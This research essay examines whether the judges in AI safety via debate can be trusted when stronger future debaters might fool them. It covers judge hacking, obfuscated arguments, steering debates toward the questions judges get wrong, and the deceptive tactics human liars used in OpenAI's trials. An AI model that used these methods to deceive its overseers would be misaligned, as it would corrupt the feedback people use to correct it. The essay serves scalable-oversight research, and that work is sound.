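# Testing debate judges with today's persuaders when future debaters will be stronger

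## How debate works and why its judges are tested by attack

Debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a method for training AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The method fails if a debater can reliably win with a false answer. Whether that can happen depends largely on the judge, so researchers test judges by having people or AI systems try to fool them.

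### Where human feedback runs out

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The first model learns to give answers people approve of, which is close enough to learning to give good answers as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones.

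Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help a person can give. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others but can recognise success. For example, few people could steer an oddly jointed robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In a third group, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so the person may approve a bad answer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of code that a model writes for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

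Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give the answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. Some of the work people would most like to hand over to AI carries this risk. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), AI safety research involves many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

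Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight: how to give accurate feedback to a system whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided.

### The rules of the game

Debate tackles the problem by setting a second, equally capable AI to look for the flaws. If its objection is also too hard for a person to assess, the first AI can point out what is wrong with the objection, and so on until the argument reaches something the person can check. In the simplest version, from Irving and colleagues, the game goes like this:

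1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (They may give the same one.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The reward is zero-sum. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

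Because the reward is zero-sum, each debater gains only if the other loses, and so has a reason to expose whatever the other is hiding. If both were rewarded whenever both appeared honest, they could settle on lies that fit together, and the judge would hear no objection. The debates are mainly used for training. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates debate with a judge who wants to know where to go on vacation. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. Red objects that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Red now seems to have won, but Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has no reply, so Blue wins. The judge might not have thought of either point without help, but can weigh both once the debaters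 have raised them.

The exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice. Red could have said that Bali is far too hot. Blue would have answered that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Red would then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, and Blue would have replied that it is January. The possible objections and replies form a large tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell argue that this path can be trusted because a skilled Red can predict which line of argument has the best chance and will choose it. If the best line fails, the others would presumably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a professional's moves but can still see who won at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

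This inference depends heavily on Red's skill. If an unskilled Red loses the argument over passports, we learn very little about whether Bali is a good choice, because a better Red might have found a decisive objection to it.

### What the judge has to contribute

Irving and Askell hypothesise that optimal play in debate, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. Irving and colleagues base their case on a simpler claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Theorems about idealised judges give the idea some support, assuming both debaters play at or near their best.

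The rules reward debaters for winning the judge's verdict, whether or not their answers are true. If true answers win, it is because the judge tends to favour them after hearing both sides, so the hypothesis that they win is partly a claim about human psychology.

Irving and Askell describe how debate could either correct a judge's bias or exploit it. An honest debater can point out a bias to a judge who is willing to correct for it, and the verdict ends up better than the judge could have reached alone. But a judge with strong confirmation bias accepts poor evidence for what he already believes and will not listen to an explanation of why it is poor. Against that judge the best strategy may be malicious, and training will lead debaters to it. Irving and colleagues raise the simplest form of this worry, that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, perhaps no reply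 will change his mind.

In both cases debate amplifies what the judge brings to it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate therefore works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it, but they call this only an intuition. The range between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also don't claim to know whether people are above the threshold.

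### Random and systematic error

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a debate-trained system is safe. They expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, but they are concerned about systematic errors, which recur on certain questions or in response to certain arguments, for example because a claim plays on human biases or emotions.

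Suppose that two judges each get one verdict in ten wrong, so both score 90% on a test of accuracy. The first judge's errors are random. The honest debater still beats the liar nine times out of ten on every kind of question, so honesty remains the winning policy and the errors only slow learning. The second judge errs only on questions that require combining probabilities, which make up a tenth of the total, and he gets all of them wrong. The liar wins every debate on those questions, so training teaches the system to deceive the judge about probability.

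Anthropic's researchers put the same point in symbols, where R is the reward the overseers give and R* is the reward they would give if they knew the correct answers. A model that understands people well enough to predict the difference, R − R*, can learn to collect reward exactly where the overseers are mistaken. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this judge hacking. It is already a practical concern where models do the judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on debaters trained with a weaker model as judge, and describes judge hacking as the default outcome unless developers add measures to restrict the debaters.

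The 90% judge could do worse in debates than his score, because debaters partly control which questions he gets. In many versions of debate, they break a large question into smaller ones and the judge rules only on the last. Irving (2025), in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that trained debaters might steer towards a strange set of final questions, mostly from the small fraction that people get wrong. A judge's error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to the error rate in the debates that matter.

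Irving and colleagues' original experiment contains a small, clear case of systematic error in a machine judge. They trained an image classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Given random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were scattered fairly widely over the digits. Two programs then debated, one committed to the true digit and the other to a false one, and took turns revealing pixels. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images, but the lies that still worked were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The likely cause was a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

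The debating programs found this weakness because they had full access to the judge and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, which nobody can do with a human judge.

### Attacking the judge on purpose

With human judges, then, someone has to search for the systematic errors. In computer security, a red team is a friendly team that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. Red-teaming a judge means having attackers try to convince the judge of false answers.

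Such a test departs from the game in one respect. In training, nobody has to lie, and both debaters are free to defend the same true answer. In a test, the experimenters assign one debater the truth and the other a falsehood. Irving and colleagues recommend this especially for human debaters, who may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that a machine would not be. They add that if the honest side wins against any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy. ("Any" is doing a lot of work there.)

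An experiment can test a judge only if the experimenters know the right answer and the judge does not. The false answer also has to be plausible. The debaters need some advantage over the judge to stand in for the superior ability of a future AI, and this is usually extra information. Irving and colleagues describe it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In one of their designs, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only what they draw and the one pixel each may reveal. Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a short story that the judge had not read and let them quote brief passages from it.

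Attackers can also aim at a particular weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) introduces rhetorical strategies into debates with known correct answers and examines whether they give one side an advantage with human judges. Choosing the weakness in advance makes the experiment cleaner, but it can only reveal weaknesses that somebody thought of. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this limit in checking judges for known biases, since judges may have others that are still unknown.

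Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who is assigned to argue for one of two answers. In Michael and colleagues' version, the assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument either way. They describe this set-up as a worst-case variant of RLHF, since a non-expert has to rely on a single, possibly deceptive expert with no one there to object. It is harsher than real RLHF, where the model may well be right more than half the time. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the difference measures what the opponent contributes.

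Human attackers have some handicaps that AI attackers may not share. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they showed the judge neither side's latest speech until both were in. Irving and Askell found that a judge could ruin the cat-and-dog game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. This is easy for an honest player, but a human liar struggles to invent details that quickly. An AI might have no such trouble, so a judge who learns to catch human liars this way may not be able to catch later AI debaters. Irving and Askell worry more generally that people may be worse at lying than at telling the truth, because they lack practice or inclination, so an honest win in an experiment could be misleading.

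Researchers test a judge against the attackers they have now, whether people or current models. But debate is meant to provide a guarantee about future debaters, which will have been trained to do whatever wins. The difference in skill between the two groups is the attacker-strength gap. Because of this gap, a judge who withstands every attack in the test may still be fooled by those future debaters.

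## What the theory assumes and what a failed attack shows

Irving and colleagues hypothesize that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater could win more often by switching to another strategy. A test of a judge therefore has to provide evidence about play at equilibrium.

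### Optimal play before a faultless judge

The formal result of Irving and colleagues comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple program that always finishes quickly, and ask which questions it can settle as it gets more help. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. If one debater may give it evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. Letting a second debater reply adds harder questions, and each further turn adds more. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

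Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice gives a count of the primes below 2^100, a 31-digit number. No judge can check that directly, so she also has to state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob chooses again, and after about 100 turns they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the true count at the start.

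Bob has a much harder job than the judge. At every turn he must know which half contains the lie, so he must be able to count primes over ranges far too large for anyone to search. If he can only guess, a careful liar can put her error in one half each time, and his chance of following it all the way down is one in 2^100. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who is, in Irving and colleagues' words, "limited but free of error", so it doesn't show how many mistakes a human judge can make before a liar starts to win.

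Irving and colleagues know that no real system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest and would sometimes miss an argument without meaning to mislead, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They also want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. In training, one model can play both sides, but experimenters who use human debaters have to find people of similar strength.

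### Debaters with limited computing power

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and measures each debater's strength only relative to the other's. When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

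Primes provide an example here too. A computer can quickly tell that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these assertions is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which one, and widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. Bob therefore loses the debate, even though he is honest and as strong as Alice.

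In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each. Alice must then say which of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction. She can't do this reliably if she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to roughly what her correct answers earn. This Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

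This guarantee also concerns an equilibrium, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response to it. If Alice can answer the subclaims, and small changes in their probabilities would not overturn her conclusion, then in every approximate equilibrium she gives the right answer with a probability above 1 − 5ε. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which three of its authors repaired by changing the definition of this stability condition.)

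"Approximate" is a strict requirement here. The amount a debater could still gain by playing better must be less than ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds of them do. With ρ at 4, ε at 1% and five levels, the limit is about 0.0000024, in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 1.

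In the theorem, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that returns the correct answer to any small question. The theorem doesn't establish how often real people would be correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses conversations between a person and a model as a kind of proof-checking, allows for human error with two quantities that each application has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone has to measure both, using the debaters available now, before the theorem can be applied to a particular use.

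### What the safety case asks of human judges

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works inside a sealed data centre on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues describe the agent as "slightly superhuman" and assume that it is not extremely superhuman.

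The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The word "global" matters in the first claim because training can settle into a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater although a very different strategy would win more often. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for diminishing returns from training as evidence that it has settled. Showing that the equilibrium is global requires evidence that the debaters have not held back from trying strategies that would win, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence.

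The second claim involves human judges. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal procedure, M, in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. M is far too large to run, so debate is meant to reach the same answers by following one branch. But M gives true answers only if the judges at the ends of the branches are mostly right. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would give the verdicts, so the developer has to bound both the human judges' systematic error and the difference between those judges and the model.

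To bound the error of the people, Buhl and colleagues propose empirical results such as trial debates. In mathematics and similar subjects, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, they can at least see whether the verdicts look reasonable or show familiar biases. Buhl and colleagues list three weaknesses of this evidence:

- It is hard to know what level of systematic error would be low enough.
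- Results from subjects with checkable answers may not carry over to subjects without them.
- Judges may have biases that nobody is aware of.

The strength of the debaters in the trial is not on this list. One could stretch the third item to include it, since a bias that only a very good debater can exploit has probably gone unnoticed, but the remedies would differ. A psychologist might discover an unknown bias with a well-designed questionnaire, whereas finding a weakness that shows only under skilled attack takes a skilled attacker. The second item is a closer parallel. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that when nobody can directly evaluate performance on the hard tasks, developers have to predict how well behaviour on easier ones will generalise. Judge tests require a similar prediction about debaters who don't exist yet.

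In their section on open problems, Buhl and colleagues ask how accurate people are in checkable subjects, which systematic errors are common, how to design the judge's task, and whether training reliably reaches equilibrium. They also note that most experiments have used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple forms of debate. They do not ask how a judge's error rate changes as the debaters improve. Elsewhere they say that a developer would need to show that "enough red-teaming has occurred" to rule out further problems with M, but not how strong the red team should be. Their case is a sketch, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of it to secure. Even so, a developer could address every weakness they list and still have tested the judges only against debaters who are bad at lying.

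### From one attacker to every attacker

Let f(J, A) be the share of debates in which attacker A gets judge J to accept a false answer, for a given set of questions, rules and opponents. A trial gives an estimate of f(J, A) for the attacker who took part. The safety case needs an upper bound on

F(J) = the maximum of f(J, A) over all attackers A that training could produce.

F(J) is at least as large as f(J, A) for any one of those attackers. A trial can therefore show that F(J) is high, but no number of debates with the same attacker can show that it is low, because more debates only make the estimate of f(J, A) for that attacker more precise.

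Suppose an attacker argues for false answers in 300 debates and loses every time. If his true success rate were 1%, he would lose all 300 only about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that his success rate is below about 1%. This conclusion holds for this attacker and for questions like the ones in the test.

Now suppose that each argument the attacker might use has a 0.3% chance of fooling the judge, and that he uses one per debate. The probability of 300 failures in a row is 0.997^300, or about 41%, so that record would be unsurprising. Suppose a second debater draws on the same stock of arguments and faces the same judge, but can come up with 1,000 arguments on each question and recognise one that works. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.997^1000, so this debater wins about 95% of debates, compared with 0.3% for the original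 attacker.

We could try to make up for the weak attacker by running more debates. To keep the stronger debater's success rate under 5%, the chance that a single argument succeeds would have to be under about 0.005%. Showing this with the weak attacker would take about 58,000 debates without the judge losing once, while 59 such debates would be enough with the stronger debater as the attacker.

These figures assume that the arguments are independent and that the debater can predict the judge. Assuming independence probably overstates the stronger debater's chances. If the 1,000 arguments are variations on ten ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the stronger debater wins only about 3% of the time. In the extreme case, every argument works on 0.3% of questions and none works on the rest. Searching through arguments then gains nothing, but a debater who could choose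 the question would win every time.

The debater also has to know which argument will work. If she picks one of her thousand at random, her success rate is back to 0.3%. But she doesn't need to predict the judge very well. Suppose she recognizes 90% of the winning arguments and mistakes 1% of the losing ones for winners. About three of the 1,000 candidates would win, and her shortlist will contain most of those and about ten losing ones. If she chooses from the shortlist at random, she fools the judge about 21% of the time, 70 times as often as the attacker in the test. How much real debaters gain this way is an empirical question, but training gives them practice at this kind of prediction because it rewards them according to the judge's verdicts.

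The calculation also leaves out arguments that no present attacker would ever think of. A test gives no evidence about the chance that one of those arguments succeeds.

### When an honest opponent may reply

So far the attacker has argued unopposed, as in consultancy. In a debate, her argument also has to survive the opponent's reply. Suppose an honest opponent can refute nine in ten of the arguments that would otherwise have fooled the judge. Each argument's chance of winning then falls to 0.03%, and a debater with 1,000 arguments to choose from wins about 26% of the time, down from 95%, provided she can predict both the replies and the verdict. But if she improves enough to search 10,000 arguments while her opponent stays the same, her win rate returns to 95%.

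In debate training, the opponent gets better too. Suppose the opponent can consider 1,000 replies, each with a 0.3% chance of exposing the false argument, and can recognise one that does. The opponent then defeats about 95% of the arguments that would have fooled the judge, and the attacker's success rate drops to about 14%. If both debaters double their searches, it drops to about 1.5%. With these numbers, making both debaters stronger favours honesty.

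The encouraging result assumes that every false argument has some reply that would expose it. If one in ten of the arguments that fool the judge had no reply he would accept, and nothing else changed, the attacker would win at least 26% of the time with 1,000 arguments and at least 95% of the time with 10,000, however skilled the opponent is.

In the two-turn version of the game that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice wins if she can make a statement such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. For a human judge, this might be a falsehood that appeals to a bias no explanation will shift, or an obfuscated argument whose flaw Bob cannot find. If such statements exist but are rare, weak attackers will hardly ever find one, so testing with them would give similar results whether the judge has a few fatal weaknesses or none.

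### Why failures count for less than successes

A successful attack gives researchers a specific failure to work on, with a question, a false answer and an argument that led the judge to accept it. One success could be a random error, so the attacker should repeat it. UK AISI's research agenda mentions early experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters won by using ambiguous language, or by making arguments with flaws that were too hard to find. Although those debaters were not superhuman, their wins led researchers to propose a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, and the hidden flaws led to the work on prover-estimator debate.

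An attack may fail because the judge is sound, or because the attacker was clumsy, tried the wrong weakness or had bad luck. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about tests in which Google DeepMind's own staff try to misuse a model. The safeguards need strengthening if the staff succeed, but if they fail, it would be naive to conclude that outsiders would fail too, because an outsider might put in much more effort.

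A failed attack is still evidence that a judge has no serious weakness, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the attacker was to find one if it existed. Suppose we put the chance of a serious weakness at 50%. If an attacker who would find such a weakness 90% of the time fails, we should lower that to about 9%. If the attacker would find it only 10% of the time, we should lower it only to about 47%. Reports of judge tests need to let readers estimate this detection rate, because without it even a long list of failed attacks can be worth very little.

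Research on image classifiers provides a well-documented precedent. In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mistake it for something else entirely. Many groups published defences and showed that they withstood known attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explained formally what was wrong with this. It defined a classifier's true risk by the worst permitted change to each image, whereas papers report the risk under one attack, which is never higher. It called the difference the classifier's "obscurity" to that attack. F(J) corresponds to the true risk, and f(J, A) to the risk under one attack.

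Uesato and colleagues then measured some of these differences with a new attack. Many earlier attacks used the classifier's gradients to calculate the most damaging change, and some defences worked mainly by making those gradients useless. The new attack instead made small random changes and kept moving in whichever direction did the most damage. It cut one defence's accuracy from 75% to under 10% and another's from 75% to zero. A defence that trained the classifier on attacked images did better, as the new attack showed only that its accuracy was below the original 47%. They also describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to attacks developed on a similar classifier, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly show that most proposed defences are incorrect.

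Human judges might not fail in the same way. Uesato and colleagues could query a classifier as often as they liked, but nobody can try thousands of slightly different arguments on one person and reset their memory in between. This makes people harder both to attack and to test. The classifiers' designers learned little from the failure of attacks that their defences happened to be good at stopping, and the same applies to human judges.

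### Which questions the judge will get

The rate f(J, A) is an average over questions, so a test that uses the wrong questions can mislead. In his post on human error for UK AISI, Irving proposes that developers assume a judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming they know which ones. This fraction is defined only relative to a distribution of questions, and he distinguishes two. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions that reach the judge at the end of a debate, once the debaters have learned to play well.

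The steering that Irving worries about could greatly raise a judge's error rate. If a judge is wrong about 1% of natural questions, and trained debaters draw 60% of the final questions from that 1%, he will be wrong 60% of the time, even though he has become no worse at judging and the debaters have used no persuasive tricks. This is the extreme case from the worked example, where the whole gain came from choosing the question rather than from searching through arguments. A test that uses natural questions, or that has the experimenters choose them, cannot detect this effect.

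Irving notes that a developer can always find out the induced distribution by observing how the trained debaters behave. This is useful, but possible only after training, and today's attackers will steer towards different questions from their successors, if they steer at all. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a similar problem when an automated auditor decides which answers to send to a judge. The judge's accuracy on the selected answers can differ from his overall accuracy, and it can drift as the systems adapt to the training.

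A reader of Irving's post asked how an experiment could ever verify ε, given that many of the questions have no known answers to check against. One reply in the discussion was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes get closer to the truth, which gives some purchase on ε if the distribution is known. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That sets the error tolerance by what is competitive instead of what is safe, and the reply admits that it "isn't amazing". (Irving's post also proposes rules that would let a debate tolerate some errors in unknown places.)

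Even with a correct value of ε, we don't know which questions the errors will fall on. UK AISI's alignment team points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while in the worst case for safety, a model can choose them. A judge who is wrong once in a thousand debates may be good enough if the errors are about trivia, but not if a debater can save that one error for the question of whether its own research is sound.

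### How strong an attacker the theory has to allow for

A defender of debate can reply that this standard is too strict. Nobody needs a judge who could withstand every conceivable attacker, and no test could show that a judge can. The maximum in F(J) covers only debaters that training can reach, with limited computing power, facing an honest opponent as strong as themselves. For Buhl and colleagues, this means slightly superhuman systems. Shah and colleagues, writing about AI safety in general, assume that capabilities will grow without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. They therefore plan for the next several steps in scale and leave much more powerful systems for later. Developers could likewise test judges against each generation of debaters before training the next, so that the attacker-strength gap never gets very wide.

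The opponent also finds flaws, which was much of the judge's work in the worked example. Marie Buhl, commenting on a forum as marie db, argues that a liar can lose on a single inconsistency in recursive debate, where the debaters focus on one subclaim after another, whereas in an ordinary human debate he could hide it among other claims. She thinks this makes honest debaters more likely to win, but says she is "pretty unsure" and wants to see what happens once models are better at debating.

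Another point in the defender's favour is that an attacker in a test has been told to lie, while a debater in training lies only if it helps her win. If two honest debaters each win half the time, always lying is a better policy only if it wins more than half of debates. Training with a judge who falls for 26% of lies would therefore still teach honesty. This protection disappears if the debater can tell in advance which lies will work. She can then search for a winning lie on every question, use it when she finds one, and otherwise tell the truth. If she finds one on 26% of questions, she wins about 63% of her debates against an honest opponent, and training will teach her to lie on those questions.

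The defender is right that the set of attackers is limited, which makes the problem much more manageable. But the first claim of the safety case is that the debaters have reached a global equilibrium, so neither could do much better with any other strategy available to it. A debater at equilibrium is therefore already exploiting any weakness in the judge that it could use for a sizeable gain. The better a developer's evidence that training has succeeded, the stronger the attackers the judge's error rate has to hold against. Trial debates with casual liars therefore provide the least support for the second claim when the first is most secure.

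Steady gains in debating skill also don't necessarily produce steady gains in fooling judges. In the worked example without an opponent, a debater who can search ten arguments wins 3% of the time, one who can search a hundred wins 26%, and one who can search a thousand wins 95%. Developers who test at every step would see the problem at a hundred arguments and could stop there. But if their best available attacker can search only ten while their trained debater can search a thousand, they would see a judge who is right 97% of the time, even though the trained debater would fool that judge 95% of the time.

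## The debaters used so far to test human judges

In 2019 no AI system could argue competently in ordinary language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed that people play every part. Two would stand in for the AI debaters, one honest and one lying, and a third would judge. Researchers who study how people use computers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, because a person does the work of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

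### People in place of machines

Irving and Askell want a debate experiment to show whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If the experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because nobody has learned to lie well. Irving and Askell therefore suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often. Even then, the debaters might all have missed a better strategy. Training them also slows the experiments, since a new task may require new debaters, or more training for the old ones, before the experimenters can test the judge again.

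Experts can serve as debaters because they know more than the judge, but most have spent their careers trying to explain their subject correctly. Irving and Askell doubt that they have much training in building misleading but consistent stories, "with the possible exception of law, politics, or philosophy". Human liars also take longer, and may give themselves away through other tells such as tone of voice or eye contact. Showing the judge a written transcript removes some of these clues but perhaps not all.

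Irving and Askell's main worry about the programme is that a method could pass an experiment even though it does not work. They would trust a negative result more.

Researchers at OpenAI tried a few debates among colleagues. In one, two experts argued about whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. The liar convinced even the layperson who had sat in on the debate. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed the mistake, so it was never corrected. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed that quantum computers can quickly solve a famously hard kind of logic problem, and every judge recognized that this was false. Two debates can't tell us much about judges, but the first shows that a liar can win without being especially good at lying.

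### What practised liars found at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI took up the proposal in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a procedure that resembles security testing more than psychology. The team ran debates, looked for dishonest tactics that worked, changed the rules to stop them, and then tried to break the new rules. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

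The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when "very smart and motivated judges" spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by replying with other questions. They also broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this breakdown did not get to present a better one.

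Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each debater had to break an argument into a few short claims, and the debate then focused on one disputed claim after another. This made evasion harder, but the dishonest debaters could now exploit ambiguity.

Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a full tub. The liar argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the trapped air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the displacement of the ice and air together does not. Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the liar chooses the meaning that makes that step true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but each argument was limited to 250 characters, and the explanation did not reliably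 convince judges.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know which step is under attack. A dishonest opponent must then either commit to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or give contradictory answers. People cannot be copied, so human debaters had to approximate this by going back to an earlier point and replaying the debate. UK AISI notes that later human experiments have not used cross-examination, and asks whether anyone can replicate its benefit.

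Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that human liars could construct obfuscated arguments on ordinary physics questions. Like the false argument about prime numbers, these contain a flaw that neither side can locate, and the team had no remedy for them. To build one, the liar starts from the false answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He asserts that this claim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends each assertion in the same way. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

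The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the liar chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar can split each claim in two in a similar way, making four claims, then eight, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

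In one of the physics debates, Barnes played both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the water squirts farther from one pipe than the other. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not say where the argument failed.

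Barnes and Christiano think such arguments are possible for every physics question they studied. Judges cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. One honest argument had about 30 steps before it was half finished. At the end points the debaters had reached, they never disagreed by more than roughly 100% against 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater.

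This is strong evidence against the rules the team tested, since a more skilled debater could use the same tactics. It does not show how often judges would fall for them. Barnes and Christiano give no success rate, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The same reply suggested that people might not be naturally good at this strategy even if trained models could use it. An experiment in which human liars rarely win by obfuscation may therefore be weak evidence of whether AI debaters would.

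Barnes and colleagues say in a footnote that even if their rules had survived the most devious strategies they could think of, they might still not have been confident that the result would hold for superhuman debaters. They call achieving that confidence "a very hard problem".

### Competitive debaters

Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could get, so they recruited from New York University's debate team. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on the team, and all 19 served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. The questions were about science fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters in length. Most readers given only 45 seconds with the text had answered these questions incorrectly.

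Participants competed on leaderboards, including a separate one for debaters who argued for the wrong answer. Before each new round, the debaters could see the probability the judge currently gave each answer, and everyone learned the correct answer at the end.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The experimenters estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had a wrong official answer.

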